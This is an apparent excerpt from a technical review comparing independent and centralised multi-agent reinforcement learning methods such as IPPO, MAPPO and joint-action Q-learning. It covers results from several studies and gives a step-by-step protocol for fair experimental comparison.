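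When a system has redundant components, the players must work out who should repair. Suppose both players' components have failed, repairing player one's costs 50, repairing player two's costs 30, and a system failure costs 300. If the system needs both components, both players should repair, and neither gains by stopping. If it needs only one, the best plan is for player two alone to repair, at a cost of 30. But against a partner that repairs half the time, each player does better by repairing. Once both repair, either could save money by stopping, but if both stop, the system fails. They may also settle on the more expensive repair, because once player one repairs, player two has no reason to.

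Results in the climbing game were similar. In 30 runs, fully central learners that chose joint actions always reached the reward of 11. IPPO and MAPPO behaved alike and failed to reach it, so MAPPO's central critic did not solve the problem.

In this study, players shared weights under both IPPO and MAPPO, with the player's index as an extra input. The small difference between the two methods might grow if the IPPO players had separate networks. The percentages come from each method's best checkpoint and best run, so they show what is achievable, not what a designer should expect from one run.

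### When learning joint actions makes players worse

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compares independent and centralised training without neural networks. Two predators chase two prey on a grid, and one predator can catch a prey alone. Every player sees all four positions. Independent Q-learners each have a table for their own five actions, while a centrally trained team has one table for its 25 joint actions and learns from the team's total reward. Each player on that team chooses its action by averaging the table over its partner's possible actions. The study used ten seeds, two grid sizes and six combinations of speed and stamina, with 200,000 episodes per run.

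Centralised training performed worse than independent training for both predators and prey. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the 5×5 grid and in all 24 on the 8×8 grid. Centrally trained predators took up to 18 steps longer to finish their captures, and they coordinated no more than independently trained ones.

In one setting, a small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, a variant in which both predators took the joint action with the highest estimated value cut the capture time from 40.8 to 23.7 steps. On the larger grid, it was 6% to 15% slower than ordinary central learning in every setting. In 80% to 94% of visits to a state on that grid, the team had never tried the joint action with the highest estimate. Untried actions had high estimates only because all estimates started at zero and most rewards were negative.

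Because of this lack of data, which method was faster also depended on how the programs broke ties. When several actions had the same estimate, the usual independent program took the first in the list, while the central program chose at random. With these defaults, independent teams playing each other finished faster than central teams in five of six settings on the large grid. When both programs chose at random, the central teams finished faster in five of the six.

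Captures were faster between two central teams partly because central prey were easier to catch. On the large grid, this usually had a larger effect than any difference between the predators. Atif and colleagues discovered this by pairing central predators with independent prey and vice versa. Had they only matched each method against itself, they would have mistaken the faster captures for evidence that central predators were better.

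### When the winner depends on the rewards

In games that mix cooperation and competition, which method performs better can depend on the reward. Pant and Yu compared the best independent learner with the best CTDE method in four classes of games, using up to ten seeds. The rewards in this comparison included a share of the other players' payoffs.

| Class of game | Independent minus CTDE | 95% interval |
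|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

The last interval includes zero, so neither approach is clearly better for reciprocity. Pant and Yu suggest that central critics do worse in the trust and collective-action games because the players' own actions keep changing how much they trust or support one another. They did not test this explanation separately.

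ISAC was the best independent learner in all four classes, but the best CTDE method varied. Only the collective-action comparison comes close to isolating the effect of what the critics receive, because it compares ISAC with MASAC, a CTDE method from the same family. In the other three classes, the algorithms also differ in other ways.

Changing only the reward can also reverse the ranking. In a game modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner was 8.1% ahead when each player received only its own payoff (private rewards), 1.7% behind when players also received a share of the others' payoffs, and 3.5% behind when everyone received the average. The leader changed between the first two reward types in 11 of the 20 games, and in nine of those the independent learner led only with private rewards. One sentence in Pant and Yu's summary gives the opposite direction for private rewards,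 but their table, figure and count of games all agree with the results given here.

A central critic may suit shared rewards better because every player's payoff then matters to everyone, but it can also fail with them. In a six-player game, three CTDE methods with deterministic policies broke down numerically in all 78 runs across both types of shared reward, and in four of 39 runs with private rewards.

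### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because "centralised" refers to different things. The central learners of Atif and colleagues must fill a table of joint actions, so they need more data as the number of combinations grows. MAPPO's critic needs no such table and only has to predict the team's future reward from a larger input. A poor result for the central learners is therefore weak evidence against MAPPO.

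Limited observation explains some of the remaining differences. In the foraging game, MAPPO had an advantage only when observation was limited, as the blocked-aisle example would suggest. The warehouse results do not fit this pattern. Robots there also see only part of the state, but MAPPO's players made so few deliveries that they had barely learned the task. With five seeds and no experiment that isolates the cause, it is unclear whether the critic, the tuning or too little exploration was responsible.

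The studies also measure success differently. IPPO can match MAPPO and still be far from optimal, as it is in redundant maintenance systems. Detecting such a gap from StarCraft win rates would require knowing how often the best possible team would win.

### Training in private with a model of the others

Some methods try to give independent players the benefits of central information before they start learning. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASTLE, which gives each player two frozen models. One summarises the player's own history, and the other predicts where each possible action would lead over the next few steps, given plausible responses from partners and opponents.

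To train the second model, a simulator returns to a recorded state and tries each of the player's five actions. The other players follow stored policies, and the program averages the outcomes of four short runs per action. During later training, a player uses only its own history and reward. At first it adds the model's output to its policy's action preferences, then it gradually reduces the output's weight to zero.

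CASTLE scored higher than IPPO in all three tasks tested, with 30 seeds each. Its normalised scores were 88.7 against IPPO's 78.1 in a chase, 92.6 against 70.7 in spreading out over landmarks, and 105.8 against 100.3 in deceiving an opponent.

The online phase is private, but building the model requires access to simulator states and to other players' policies, some of which MAPPO produced. When the model for each task was trained only on data from the other two, CASTLE no longer beat the strongest independent baseline on any of the three, and in the chase it scored 72.4, below plain IPPO. The study does not compare CASTLE with any centralised method. It therefore supports using a simulator to prepare players that must later learn alone, but not the claim that modelling the other players makes centralised training unnecessary.

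### Running a fair comparison

A designer who wants to know whether a central critic helps should change as little else as possible. Weight sharing needs its own test, which gives four versions to train:

| | Critic receives own observation | Critic receives everyone's observations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | strictly independent PPO | MAPPO without sharing |
| Shared networks | IPPO as in the StarCraft study | MAPPO with sharing |

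Comparing the two versions in a row shows the effect of the critic's input, and comparing those in a column shows the effect of sharing. Only the top-left version counts as independent. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every version the same number of tuning trials, and tune on different seeds from those used in the final test. Reusing IPPO's best settings for MAPPO is not equal tuning.
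2. Count all the steps each version takes in the environment, including pretraining. Bhustali and colleagues gave IPPO and MAPPO 20 million steps each, but methods that reuse old data only 2.5 million. Their comparison of IPPO with MAPPO is fair in this respect, while comparisons across the two groups need more care.
3. Match the small details, such as how players choose between equally good actions. Also test each version against random players, and check how much of the game it has explored.
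4. Use at least ten seeds and the same starting conditions for each version. With five seeds, an exact two-sided signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.06, even if one method wins every time. With ten, it can go down to 0.002.
5. Decide beforehand whether to evaluate the final policies or the best checkpoint, and choose checkpoints on separate episodes. Report every run.
6. Combine players from different runs. Ten runs of a two-player team give ten original pairs and 90 mixed ones. If the mixed pairs do much worse, the players rely on habits that only their training partners share. In competitive games, also pair each method with the other in both roles.
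7. Record how the players work together as well as their reward, for example how often they choose the same task or stand idle.

A large performance drop in mixed pairs matters a great deal if each owner trains its own player, but not if the designer will always deploy players from one run together.

### Which to choose

Players that must keep learning alongside players with other owners need independent training. The designer can still prepare them in a simulator, but should test how they learn without it.

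If one owner trains the whole team in a simulator, a central critic is most promising when a few players share a reward and each cannot see something that strongly affects it. If every player sees nearly everything, strictly independent PPO is the better starting point, since the central critic's extra input mostly repeats what the local critic has. IPPO is also easier to set up and has fewer settings to tune, according to *EU-ETS under attack?*. With many players, the central critic's input can become unwieldy. Joining 50 observations of 18 numbers each gives it 900 inputs, compared with 18 for a local critic.

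For games with mixed motives, the designer should test both methods with the rewards the players will actually receive. A ranking of the methods under shared rewards is a poor guide if each player will later receive only its own reward.

If players have to divide up work or reach an outcome where one player's mistake is heavily penalised, neither critic is likely to be enough. If the team is small and players can communicate during play, a controller that chooses their joint action is worth trying first. Otherwise, the designer should try optimistic updates, such as hysteretic learning, or better sampling of joint actions before building a larger critic.
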